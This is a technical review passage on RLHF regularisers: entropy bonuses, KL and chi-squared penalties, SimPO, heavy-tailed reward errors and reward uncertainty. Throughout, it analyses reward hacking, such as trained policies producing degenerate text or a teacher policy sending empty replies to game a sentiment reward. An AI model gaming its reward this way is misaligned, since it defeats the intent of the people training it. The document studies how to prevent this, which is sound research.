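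The KL-penalised runs used a coefficient of 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. For the entropy bonus, Çağatan and Akgün tried six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. The learning rates were 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ for the smallest and largest models, and 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the middle one. They trained more than 40 configurations, each for about one pass through the data. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often a model's summary was better than the human one.

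At 1 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model won 30–35% of these comparisons before reinforcement learning, and good KL-penalised runs raised this to 50–55%. With an entropy bonus and the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every coefficient led to over-optimisation. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ made training stable and gave reasonably good win rates, but a run at that rate without the bonus also won about 50% of the time, so the bonus does not explain the improvement.

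The 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse. None of its maximum-entropy runs beat the fine-tuned model they started from, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with a KL penalty.

During training, entropy declined and settled in the successful runs but rose in the over-optimised ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the bonus makes reward hacking worse. The correlation is consistent with this, but the rise in entropy could equally be a result of over-optimisation.

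They also tracked the KL divergence from the reference model. In a well-tuned KL-penalised run, it grew at first and then increased only slowly, but in the maximum-entropy runs it kept growing almost linearly. The 1B and 2.8B models ended at nearly the same divergence, yet the 1B model remained usable and the 2.8B model collapsed. The final divergence alone therefore does not determine whether a policy over-optimises.

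### Smaller updates and a reversed sign

The 2.8B model still over-optimised when Çağatan and Akgün used much tighter clipping than usual, which suggests that these failures weren't due only to overly large optimiser steps, a problem that could arise under any objective. RLOO as implemented here uses PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, usually 20%, in one round of updates. For this model, they reduced the limit to as little as 0.01%, at the lowest learning rate.

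Çağatan and Akgün also measured the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy. It stayed stable in the KL-penalised runs, even when a weak penalty let the policy over-optimise. It increased over time in the maximum-entropy runs, including those that ended with good win rates. Since both groups of runs used the same algorithm, the objective must account for at least part of the difference. They suggest that optimising reward without an effective regulariser produces sharper gradients, which lead to larger changes in the policy.

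The most informative control reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that training rewarded the policy for being predictable. This should help if high entropy caused the over-optimisation, and it did help with the 1B model. At the learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at which every maximum-entropy run had failed, coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 gave stable training, and 0.05 matched the win rates of the KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 restrained the policy too little, and 0.2 or more stopped it from improving.

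With the 2.8B model, no coefficient gave a stable improvement over the fine-tuned model. The ranking of the coefficients also changed. Coefficients below 0.05 stalled training, while those of 0.1 or more eventually led to over-optimisation.

There is a mathematical reason to expect unreliable results. Expected reward minus entropy is a convex function of the policy's probabilities, so its maximum is always at a policy that gives one response with certainty. Such a policy has zero entropy, so the optimum is the response with the highest proxy reward, just as it would be without the entropy term. Any protection has to come from the path that training takes towards this optimum.

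Minimum-entropy training looks promising at first. Before the first update, the policy is identical to the reference model, so rewarding responses that are likely under the policy is the same as rewarding responses that are likely under the reference model. This is the second component of the KL penalty, which an entropy bonus lacks. But the reward changes with the policy. Once a flawed response has become likely, minimum-entropy training rewards the policy for writing it, while a KL penalty would still take into account how likely the response was under the reference model. This may explain why reversing the sign of the entropy bonus worked for a while in some runs, but it does not explain why the two model sizes responded to the coefficients in opposite ways.

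### An uneven comparison of strengths

Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy term, but not the KL penalty, by the length of the response, which complicates the comparison between the two regularisers. For a summary of 53 tokens, a KL coefficient of 0.05 is equivalent to 53 × 0.05 = 2.65 on the scale of the entropy coefficients. The highest entropy coefficient they tried was 0.5, so for summaries of that length the experiment compared a fairly strong KL penalty with entropy bonuses at least five times weaker.

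At that strength, an entropy bonus can barely limit the reward's effect on the policy. Çağatan and Akgün rescaled the proxy rewards to a standard deviation of about 1. If a flawed summary scores one standard deviation above a good one of the same length, the best policy makes the flawed one exp(53/0.5) ≈ 10⁴⁶ times as likely, even at the highest coefficient. With the KL penalty, the corresponding factor is exp(1/0.05), about 500 million, and it multiplies the reference model's odds. Those odds can cancel the factor if the reference model gives each token of the flawed summary about a third less probability, on average, than each token of the good one.

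The number of meaningless strings limits how strong the entropy bonus can be. With three acceptable tokens per step, good summaries receive most of the probability only if their reward exceeds that of meaningless strings by more than 9.7 times the coefficient. That gap is 4.9 standard deviations at a coefficient of 0.5. At 2.65, where the bonus would match the KL penalty in strength, it is nearly 26, and few reward models are likely to separate the two so widely. An entropy bonus weak enough to keep the text coherent is therefore too weak to counter a reward error of ordinary size.

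These calculations describe the optimum, which the training runs may never have approached. But they suggest that the failure comes more from the uniform prior than from a poor choice of coefficients.

Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens avoids part of the problem. Shen computes entropy only over the tokens to which the policy already assigns the highest probability, reasoning that a pretrained model's least likely tokens are rarely the right ones. In the toy problem, this version helped even when 5 or fewer of the 100,000 actions were optimal. Shen developed it to improve exploration on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, so its success there does not show that it would withstand a flawed reward model. The restriction also brings back some of the reference model's knowledge, because the set of plausible tokens initially comes from that model.

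### SimPO and the same objective on fixed data

Entropy regularisation has one apparent success in training on human preferences, a method called SimPO. It fits a policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model or a reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced it as a simpler alternative to DPO, and Çağatan and Akgün show that its objective follows from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

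The derivation starts from the best policy under an entropy bonus, which is proportional to exp(r(x, y)/α). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α·log π(y|x) + α·log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(α·log π(y_w|x) − α·log π(y_l|x)).

A developer can now adjust the policy until its own probabilities predict people's choices. DPO comes from the same steps with a KL penalty, which puts log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)] in place of log π(y|x). SimPO divides each log probability by the length of its response and subtracts a target margin γ, so its loss for each pair is

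−log σ((α/|y_w|)·log π(y_w|x) − (α/|y_l|)·log π(y_l|x) − γ).

Çağatan and Akgün divide by length after cancelling log Z. This is not quite valid, because the temperature then differs between the two responses. Starting with a length-dependent temperature gives the same loss with one additional term inside σ, α·(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|). For α = 2 and responses of 200 and 300 tokens, this term is about 0.003. Typical margins are between 0.5 and 1.5, so the error is negligible. The margin does not come from the maximum-entropy objective.

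Both additions improved SimPO's results. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SimPO and with DPO, and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions that corrects for length. SimPO won 21.5% of the comparisons and DPO won 15.1%. Removing the margin lowered SimPO's win rate to 16.8%, and removing the division by length lowered it to 11.9%.

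A longer response usually has a lower total log probability because its probability is a product of more factors. If people preferred the longer of two responses, a loss based on totals forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences until the longer response is more probable than the shorter one. Models trained this way wrote long, repetitive text. For these models, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log probability per token was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for SimPO and 0.59 for DPO.

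SimPO can work where online maximum-entropy training fails, because its policy never searches for high-scoring responses. Its loss is computed only on responses already in the dataset, most of them coherent, and includes no entropy bonus for strings outside it. A policy that matched the maximum-entropy optimum on every possible string would give meaningless strings a combined probability that reflects how many there are. But training starts from a fine-tuned model and does little directly to make such strings more likely. Meng and colleagues found that the policy's KL divergence from its starting point stayed reasonably small, which they credit to small learning rates, varied data and the tendency of large models to retain what they have learnt.

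Çağatan and Akgün add that the margin may partly replace the reference model. In DPO, the reference model contributes log[π0(y_w|x)/π0(y_l|x)] to each comparison. When they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the batch average of this term stayed within a narrow range, so a fixed margin could have a similar effect. However, a fixed margin does not vary with the difficulty of the pair.

This protection depends on stopping training in time. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with SimPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, and the model over-optimised at every margin, more so at larger ones. It performed well at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. In *ECHO* (2026), tripling the length of training raised the share of degenerate outputs from 0.7% to 28%, or to 80% when training updated all the model's parameters. Two public reward models scored the shorter run's responses above those of the fine-tuned starting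 model on 63–65% of prompts, but the longer run's on only 33–34%. Meng and colleagues had warned that, without explicit regularisation towards a reference model, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's outputs degenerated.

### How far the evidence goes

Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with one random seed, on one task with very short outputs, using models that were already small and old at the time. A language model judged the results. Even so, bad luck is unlikely to explain why the 2.8B model failed at all six coefficients and both learning rates. It is harder to say how a much larger model would behave on varied requests. Çağatan and Akgün think stronger models on harder tasks may be less prone to over-optimisation, although in their experiments the 2.8B model was more fragile than the 1B model.

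Their results are much stronger evidence that an entropy bonus fails to prevent over-optimisation than that it causes it. If the bonus were the main cause, the damage should grow with its coefficient, but at the higher learning rate the 1B model failed with every coefficient from 0.01 to 0.5. Reversing the sign of the bonus came closest to a causal test, and it produced opposite results for the two model sizes.

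Work on agents makes the causal claim look weaker still. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes training runs in which entropy rose sharply because updates lowered the probability of valid action sequences. Degenerate outputs became more common as entropy rose, across several models and two training algorithms. Since training itself can produce this pattern, the same pattern in the Reddit summaries need not have come from the bonus.

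Some evidence points the other way. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained three models with DPO, using different strengths of pull towards the reference model, and then optimised each against a learned reward while measuring its true accuracy on school mathematics problems. The models trained with the strongest pull had the lowest entropy, and later training exploited the reward's errors faster in these models. The paper suggests that low-entropy policies produce responses unlike those the reward model learnt from. Its theoretical argument is faulty because it claims that a higher temperature lowers entropy but cites a result that implies the opposite. The measurements may still be right, but the strength of the pull also differed between the models, so entropy may not be what made them vulnerable.

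Entropy can also be useful when a separate requirement maintains quality. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximises entropy only among policies that meet a quality requirement, with or without a KL constraint. Its policies gave more varied responses than ordinary RLHF, with competitive quality, both on fixed data and in online training. When an entropy bonus is added to the reward, a policy can compensate for worse responses with more randomness. The quality requirement prevents this, provided that quality is measured reliably.

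Çağatan and Akgün draw a wider conclusion, that methods without a reference model may face fundamental limits in online training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide a counterexample. Their method penalises the squared size of the gradient of the expected proxy reward. This steers training towards policies whose score changes little when the network's parameters change slightly, on the theory that sharp peaks in the proxy reward are often errors. They did not test an entropy bonus, but they did compare their method with a KL penalty, tuning the strength of each, on general instructions with Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results:

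| Model size | Before RL | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The figures are win rates against reference answers, and Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early according to its win rate in training. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty at all three sizes without using a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if the proxy reward has a broad region of wrong but high scores. Unlike an entropy bonus, the penalty depends on the shape of the reward around the current policy and does not favour text merely because it is unlikely.

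## Where a KL penalty to the reference model also fails

A KL penalty penalizes responses that are rare under the reference model, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. Suppose training moves a small probability p onto a group of responses to which the reference model gave a total probability of q. The KL divergence is then slightly less than p·log(p/q). If the reference model had made those responses a thousand times rarer, the divergence would be only 6.9p higher. Reward errors that grow faster than this logarithm as responses become rarer can overwhelm the penalty at any temperature. The penalty can also fail because the reference model gives some bad behaviour more probability than the people it imitates would.

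As of 2026, the KL penalty is the most common regulariser in RLHF, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far a policy can follow a faulty proxy but does not repair it. The paper adds that some recent large training runs, including one with rule-based rewards, have worked without the penalty.

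### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Their results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if

exp(c·t)·P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every c > 0,

which means that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

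For example, suppose that P(X > t) = 1/t² for responses from the reference model. An error above 10,000 then has a probability of one in 100 million. A policy that raises this to one in a thousand, and otherwise keeps the reference model's relative probabilities, adds at least about 10 to the mean proxy reward (0.001 × 10,000). The KL divergence is 0.001·log(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999·log(0.999) ≈ 0.01 nats. A higher threshold makes the same gain even cheaper, whereas with an exponential tail, P(X > t) = exp(−t), the cost stays near 10 nats:

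| Threshold t | Probability moved above t | KL, tail 1/t² | KL, tail exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy has a mean proxy reward above the target and stays within the limit. The policy multiplies the probability of every response whose proxy reward is above some threshold by the same factor, which a language model can in principle do. If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero can barely change its mean, so practically all of the gain in proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

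Control as inference also fails when U is heavy-tailed under the reference model. The normalising constant Z is the reference model's average of exp(U/α), which is then infinite at every temperature α. The tilted distribution therefore does not exist, and the KL-penalised objective has no maximum.

Kwa and colleagues find the same weakness in a policy that samples from the reference model and keeps only responses with a proxy reward above some threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. A very high score is then almost always due to a very large error and is not evidence of quality.

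No language model with a limited context can have a heavy-tailed reward, because it can write only finitely many responses and one of them has the highest score. The theorem still matters in practice if the scores follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values. Clipping the reward to a fixed range prevents the problem but can introduce a new error. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for instance, would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Kwa and colleagues also point out that their low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may find others. They are more worried about developers who adjust α during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. A policy trained this way can raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, and it may give up quality elsewhere to keep the divergence from exceeding the target.

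### Light-tailed errors and the need for independence

The same paper has a positive theorem. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal KL-penalised policy's mean true reward grows without limit as α approaches zero. (The tails also have to be lighter than exponential, since otherwise the optimum stops existing once α is small enough.)

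The reason is that the tilted distribution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(V/α)·exp(X/α). If V and X are independent under the reference model, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. The policy therefore earns exactly the same true reward as it would if trained on V at the same temperature. The error's only harm is to add KL divergence that does not increase the true reward.

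To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia model's scores were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for Llama's texts. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a reference model.

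Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method developed for attacking language models. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. The same divergence would allow a policy to produce only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger search might still find something worse.

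Gao and colleagues repeatedly measured over-optimisation, although the positive theorem seems to predict that it won't happen if rewards are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because errors depend on the true reward. Exploiting the reward model, for instance by padding a response, often makes the response worse.

Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can limit how much the true reward improves. In one of the paper's examples, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Very high scores come almost entirely from responses with V between −1 and 1, because only these can have large errors. As the required score rises, the mean true reward approaches 1 and goes no higher. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among these responses, those with V near 1 need the smallest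 error to reach the required score.) Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### How much reward a KL budget can buy

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the reward–KL frontier, the highest mean reward any policy can reach at each KL divergence from the reference model. The tilted distribution satisfies r(y) = α·log[π*(y)/π0(y)] + α·log Z. Averaging this equation over π*, then over π0, and subtracting gives

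E_π*[r] − E_π0[r] = α·[KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*)].

In the three-response example at α = 1, the two divergences are 0.21 and 0.15, and the mean proxy reward rises by their sum, 0.36.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that this formula disproves the earlier finding that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. But for normally distributed rewards the two agree exactly. If the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal under the reference model, a budget of K nats buys

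√(2K) standard deviations of proxy reward and ρ·√(2K) standard deviations of true reward,

where ρ is the correlation between them. Ten nats buy 4.5 standard deviations of proxy reward and, with a correlation of 0.7, 3.1 standard deviations of true reward. The true reward never falls as long as the correlation is positive.

The three-response example behaves very differently, although its proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.94 under the reference model:

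| KL budget (nats) | Proxy reward, optimising the proxy | True reward, optimising the proxy | True reward, optimising the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.42 |
| 0.21 | 1.66 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| 1.0 | 2.28 | 1.36 | 1.96 |
| 3.0 | 3.40 | 0.87 | 2.00 |

Over the first few hundredths of a nat of KL divergence from the reference model, optimising the proxy improves the policy nearly as much as optimising the true reward would. By three nats, optimising the proxy has made the policy worse than the reference model, while optimising the true reward would already have reached the maximum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trace this loss to a factor of exp(error/α) in the weight the policy gives each response. For the flawed response, which the proxy overrates by 5 points, this factor is 148 at α = 1 and about 22,000 at α = 0.5.

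The frontier can also be estimated before any training. When the policy optimises r, the gain in any reward r′ equals the covariance of r′ with exp(r/α)/Z over responses from the reference model. A developer could therefore sample responses from that model, score them, and forecast the effect of each temperature α. If people also rated the samples, the developer could forecast the true reward in the same way.

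However, such a forecast can miss the errors that matter most. A flaw with a reference probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. If it doesn't appear, the forecast for α = 0.5 in the three-response example would be a true reward of about 1.76 instead of 0.87.

In experiments on summarisation and safety, best-of-n sampling came close to the frontier at every budget. PPO and GRPO (which compares each response with others to the same prompt) stayed well below it even after extensive tuning. The frontier was for a learned reward, so a policy that reaches it is not guaranteed to be better under the true reward.

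### A reference model that imitates people

Korbak defended the reference model as a source of human knowledge and values that the reward model might lack. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, object that the reference model only predicts what people would do. It has to give some probability to behaviour those people would never show when its training data does not determine what they would do.

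Keeping a policy close to a good imitation of a trusted person does not guarantee that it stays close to the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but a model that imitates them gives it a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence from the person to the model is only 0.005 nats, so the imitation is very good by the usual measure. Yet a policy identical to the model has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from the person.

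The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives each a prior probability of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. After any event happens for the first time, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. This KL limit depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the event, the reward function and the target reward, but not on how safely the people behaved.

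The proof pairs every hypothesis about the people with a second one that makes the same predictions until the new event and predicts reward-maximising behaviour from then on. The second hypothesis has a program L bits longer, so its prior probability is lower by a factor of at most 2^L. Data from before the event can't change this factor, however much of it the imitator has seen. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−L. Switching to that behaviour adds at most 0.69·L nats to a policy's KL divergence from the imitator, or about 21 nats if L is 30, and continuing it adds nothing more.

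More training data helps only because more of the simple events will already have occurred in it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real language model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so they tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B. The base model served as the reference and also played a student. The policy played a teacher, and a sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, which gave the policy its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the policy's architecture kept its total KL divergence from the base model below 10 or 20 nats.

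At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the teacher learnt to send empty replies. The student then also sent empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral (0.5), and the short turns left room for more rewards. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because after those the base model also assigned a high probability to more empty replies. At 10 nats, the policy did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

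A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference model does in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore a student in even that share of real conversations, so they infer that the policy was further from real people than from the model of them. They also found that longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, although the budget per token was smaller. The policy's behavior can therefore change a lot even when the KL divergence per token is low.

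The experiment shows that a policy can steer a language model into a simple pattern and keep it there while incurring only a small KL penalty. The theorem requires reward-maximising behaviour to be generally simple enough for this, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show that it is.

The proposed alternative is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and an equally plausible one gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Averaging the two gives the third action a probability of 0.05, which a policy could raise to 1 with a KL divergence of 3 nats. Taking the lowest values gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0, so no finite KL limit permits the third action. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that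 the imitator asks a person for help.

If the true description of the people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would, so a policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the people. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They know of no practical way to compute such an imitator. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the same possibility might be missing from every model.

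### Squaring the probability ratio

A more direct remedy for rare, overrated responses is a penalty that rises faster with rarity. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π(y)²/π0(y) − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π0(y) over the policy's responses, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself. Moving probability p onto responses with a reference probability of q adds about p²/q to chi-squared. In the heavy-tailed example, moving 0.001 above the threshold of 10,000 adds 0.001²/10⁻⁸ = 100 to chi-squared but only 0.01 nats to KL. Chi-squared also increases by about 100 in the other two rows of that table, so raising the threshold no longer lowers the penalty for the same gain.

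Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a statistical reason for this choice. Developers can measure a reward model's mean squared error, ε², on responses from the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the trained policy's responses is then at most

√((1 + χ²)·ε²).

The chi-squared divergence thus limits how much accuracy the reward model can lose as the policy moves away from the reference model. In the three-response example, ε is only 0.16, which would look excellent in a test. The KL-penalised policy at α = 0.5 has a chi-squared divergence of about 256, so its average error can be at most 2.53, and the actual error equals this bound.

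Huang and colleagues use a penalty of α·(χ²/2 + KL). The KL term is there for technical reasons, because it keeps every probability above zero. If the rewards span a range of R, the best policy can make a response at most 1 + R/α times as likely as the reference model does, whereas a KL penalty alone allows a factor of up to exp(R/α). The difference is large in the three-response example:

| Temperature α | Flawed response, KL | Flawed response, mixed | True reward, KL | True reward, mixed |
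|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.3% | 1.48 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 0.6% | 0.87 | 1.51 |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 1.72 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 3.1% | 0.00 | 1.94 |

The mixed penalty lets the policy shift from the ordinary response to the better one, because both are common under the reference model, while the flawed response remains rare. Over-optimisation still occurs, but only below a temperature of about 0.1, and the true reward peaks at 1.94 instead of 1.49.

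Their method, χPO, applies this penalty to training on a fixed set of comparisons. It changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the comparisons cover well. The corresponding result for DPO depends on how well the comparisons cover every policy the model could adopt, and no practical dataset could cover all of a language model's possible policies well. However, the constants in χPO's guarantee grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best α depends on quantities nobody can observe.

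They tested χPO on the Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. These are the win rates, averaged over three random seeds:

| α | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

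χPO tolerates weak regularisation and long training far better. At the best setting for each method, though, the difference is within the noise, and χPO's penalty is stronger at any given α because it includes DPO's. The results therefore support χPO as protection against a badly chosen α, but not as a way to reach a higher peak.

Çağatan and Akgün report in one clause that they could not reproduce these results, but they do not describe what they tried, so their report is hard to weigh. The failure is more worrying because their own experiments used the same dataset and family of models. But they also failed to reproduce published DPO results on a different dataset, so small differences in implementation may matter a great deal.

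*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also uses the chi-squared divergence, but applies it to the states and actions that a policy visits instead of its choices in each state. The method was tested in four settings, including RLHF. In simulated environments known for reward hacking, regularising visits gave a higher true reward than regularising choices, and chi-squared often did better than KL and was less sensitive to its coefficient. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the distinction mostly disappears, because the final state contains the whole response. It matters more for agents, because a slightly different choice can lead to very different states.

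They also prove that optimising a proxy with this penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. The guarantee requires a correlation ρ between the two rewards under the reference policy. Measured in standard deviations under that policy, the true reward rises by at least

[(gain in proxy reward) − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)] / ρ.

In the three-response example, this guarantees a mean true reward of at least 1.46 for the mixed penalty at α = 0.5, and the actual mean is 1.51. Developers could estimate ρ by having people rate a sample of the reference model's responses, although a small sample might again contain none of the flawed ones.

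To address the problem that Kwa and colleagues raised, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with the Rényi divergence in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. The Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that a policy within a fixed Rényi divergence of the reference model can gain only a limited amount of reward. In their experiments, which included attacks on the reward model through particular tokens, higher-order Rényi divergences also kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than KL did.

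Like KL, these penalties penalise a rare response equally whether its high score is right or wrong. If the third response's true reward were 5, the KL-penalised policy at α = 0.25 would get an average reward of 4.99, while the policy with the mixed penalty would get only 1.78.

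## Putting uncertainty about the reward into the objective

Training needs a reward posterior to penalise a doubtful high score and leave a well-supported one alone. This posterior is a probability distribution p(r|y) over the true reward of each response y, given the evidence so far. The training objective uses only one number per response, so the distribution has to be reduced to a single score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that control as inference gives a score above the posterior's average, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. A worst-case argument leads to almost the same formula, but with two signs reversed, so uncertainty makes the response less attractive.

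### Averaging over the posterior

Control as inference sets the probability of optimality from a known reward. If the reward is uncertain, we can apply the same rule to each possible value and average over the posterior:

p(O = 1 | y) ∝ E[exp(r/α)]

By Bayes' rule, the policy is then proportional to π0(y)·E[exp(r/α)]. Ordinary KL-penalised training would have the same optimum if it gave each response the score

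r_opt(y) = α·log E[exp(r/α)].

This is the formula that K-learning uses for an action with an uncertain reward. By Jensen's inequality, it is never below the posterior mean. For a normal posterior with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals μ + σ²/(2α). (A normal distribution has no maximum, so exp(r/α) can't strictly be a probability here, but the formula still works.)

Suppose one response has a certain reward of 2, while another's reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The uncertain response has a 69% chance of being worse. At α = 0.5, however, its score is 1 + 4/1 = 5, so if the reference model produces both equally often, the policy produces the uncertain one about 400 times as often as the certain one.

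This happens because conditioning on O = 1 changes our beliefs about the reward as well as the choice of response. If we condition on the uncertain response being optimal, its mean reward becomes μ + σ²/α = 9, four standard deviations above the original estimate. The lottery player who conditions on success makes the same mistake. Levine's fix for random environments also works here. If we keep p(r|y) fixed and vary only the policy, the exponential average disappears and the score is the mean, 1. Control as inference therefore either favours uncertainty or ignores it, but doesn't penalise it as a cautious objective would.

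### An adversary who distorts the posterior

To get caution, Hahami and colleagues add an adversary who replaces the posterior p with another distribution Q, at a cost of α times the KL divergence from p. The score is the worst result the adversary can achieve:

r_pess(y) = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + α·KL(Q‖p) } = −α·log E[exp(−r/α)]

The algebra is the same as for the tilted distribution, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice is Q(r) ∝ p(r)·exp(−r/α). The resulting score is known in finance as the entropic risk measure, and for a normal posterior it is μ − σ²/(2α). In the example, the adversary moves the mean from 1 to −7, the penalty for that shift adds back 4, and the score is −3. The policy now chooses the response that is certainly worth 2 with odds of about 22,000 to 1.

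In ordinary regularised training, the limits on the adversary don't depend on the evidence behind each reward. The adversary here can change only rewards that are uncertain.

The familiar three responses show how much depends on the sign. Suppose the posterior for the flawed response has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while the other two rewards are known. The table gives the mean true reward of the best policy:

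| Temperature α | Optimistic score | Posterior mean | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.96 |

With the pessimistic score, lowering α no longer causes over-optimisation, because the deduction for uncertainty grows as the KL penalty weakens. The two are linked because Hahami and colleagues use the same α for both, for simplicity. They acknowledge that the two temperatures serve different purposes and could differ.

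### Optimism with feedback, pessimism without

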